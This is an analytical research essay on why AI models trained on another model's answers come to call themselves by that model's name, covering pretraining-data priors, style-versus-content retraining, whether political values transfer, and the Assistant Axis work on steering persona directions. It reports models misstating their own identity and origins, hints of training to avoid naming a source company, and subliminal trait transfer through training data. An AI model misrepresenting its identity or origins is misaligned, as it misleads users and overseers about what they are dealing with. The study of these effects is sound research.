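The likely cause is chatbot text in the pretraining data. OLMo 3's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, and this kind of data includes conversations that people have pasted onto web pages with the speakers labelled. A model that learns to predict such pages learns which style goes with which name. When it is later trained to write in one of those styles, the matching name becomes a more probable answer to "Who are you?" In symbols,

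P(name | style) ∝ P(style | name) × P(name)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 labelled chatbot conversations on the web come from ChatGPT and 5 from Claude. A model with no information except that it is a chatbot should call itself ChatGPT 95% of the time. Suppose also that a certain style appears in 80% of Claude's conversations and 2% of ChatGPT's. The odds that a conversation in that style comes from Claude rather than ChatGPT are 5 × 0.8 to 95 × 0.02, or 4 to 1.9, so a model that writes in that style should call itself Claude about 68% of the time.

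This account fits several other results. The trained models mostly named an older, more famous version of the model that had taught them. For example, a Qwen model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers said it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That mistake is much more likely to come from old web pages than from a hidden signal in the answers. Training on answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on what OLMo called itself, presumably because its pretraining data contained too little labelled text in their styles. The effect also transfers easily between model families, unlike most subliminal learning from lists of numbers.

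In a rough comparison of the experiment's nine base models, those with more recent pretraining data picked up a name more easily. Pythia was the only one whose claims to be GPT didn't clearly increase after training on GPT-4o's answers, and its training text dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Pythia is also an old and weak model, so the result may have other causes.

To separate style from content, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude's answers in caveman English ("Brazil have Rio de Janeiro") and remove the formatting. They then took three assistants that had reacted strongly to the original answers and retrained them on the rewritten answers. The effect almost disappeared in two of them. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its original 66 points, so something in the content also mattered there, perhaps what Claude chooses to include in an answer.

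A claim to be Claude is still better evidence of copying than a claim to be ChatGPT, because it is rarer among models that haven't trained on Claude's answers. It could become more common if developers train their models not to say "ChatGPT", since other names would then come up more often. In its hidden reasoning, K3 mentioned OpenAI as a company to avoid naming three times as often as Anthropic, which hints at such training. But that training alone probably wouldn't make the Kimi K2 models claim to be Claude so consistently. If we ignore the GPT claims in OLMo's answers before training, Claude accounts for only about a sixth of the remaining names, far below Kimi's 95% to 100%. That comparison rests on about seven Claude claims from one model, and newer web text will contain more of Claude's writing.

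A model also seems able to inherit Claude's name without its political positions. An assistant version of Qwen3.5 called itself Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% for the control. When the researchers then asked it 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each, it still asserted the Chinese government's position far more often than Claude did. For example, it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 described the island's status as contested every time.

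Chinese politics is a hard test, though, because Chinese developers have a legal reason to train those answers in firmly, and everyday requests rarely lead Claude to express a view on Taiwan. Tang and Yen found that harm avoidance can pass from teacher to student through ordinary science and maths answers, so the Qwen result doesn't show that values never transfer this way. The researchers also trained only one student in each condition.

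### Where the common character comes from

If K3, Claude and GPT all resemble a general type of assistant, that type needs an explanation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that type inside three models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. They averaged the model's internal activity for each role, then calculated the directions in which these averages differed most.

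In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to sober professionals such as reviewers and consultants. The order of the roles along it was very similar, with a correlation above 0.92 for every pair. When the models answered as themselves, they were close to the professional end. Other directions were less similar across the models. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with them was below 0.61. The default personas also differed in emphasis. Gemma's was calm and methodical, Qwen's was more like a teacher, and Llama's was patient and diplomatic.

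The figure of 0.92 should be compared with a null baseline. Any model that has read a lot of text will represent a consultant and a ghost very differently, and all three models played the same roles and answered the same questions. Some of the agreement therefore reflects what the words mean and would appear even in models with quite different values. It is more informative that three companies' assistants all ended up near the same end of the scale.

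Lu and colleagues also looked for the scale in base models. They ran Gemma 2's base version on answers the assistant version had written, and found nearly the same main directions. Some similarity was expected, since both versions were processing identical text. In a second test, which avoids this problem, they added the assistant direction to the activity of two base models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and had them continue sentences such as "My job is to". The models then described helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants more often, and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. So the base models already contained something like the assistant's character, and it resembled a helpful human professional. This fits the standing-variation route, in which web text supplies the character and each developer's post-training makes it the default.

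Lu and colleagues found that post-training ties a model only loosely to this default. They told Qwen 3 it was an economist and asked where it came from, and it correctly said Alibaba had developed it. When they shifted its internal activity away from the assistant direction, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Long conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, also moved models away from the default without this intervention. If a model's account of its origins can change this much without new training, it is less surprising that one line in a system prompt made GLM sound like Claude.

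Human text may not be the only source of the character. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so the helpful consultant in these base models could come partly from text written by earlier chatbots. Repeating the steering test on a capable base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would show whether human writing is enough to produce it.
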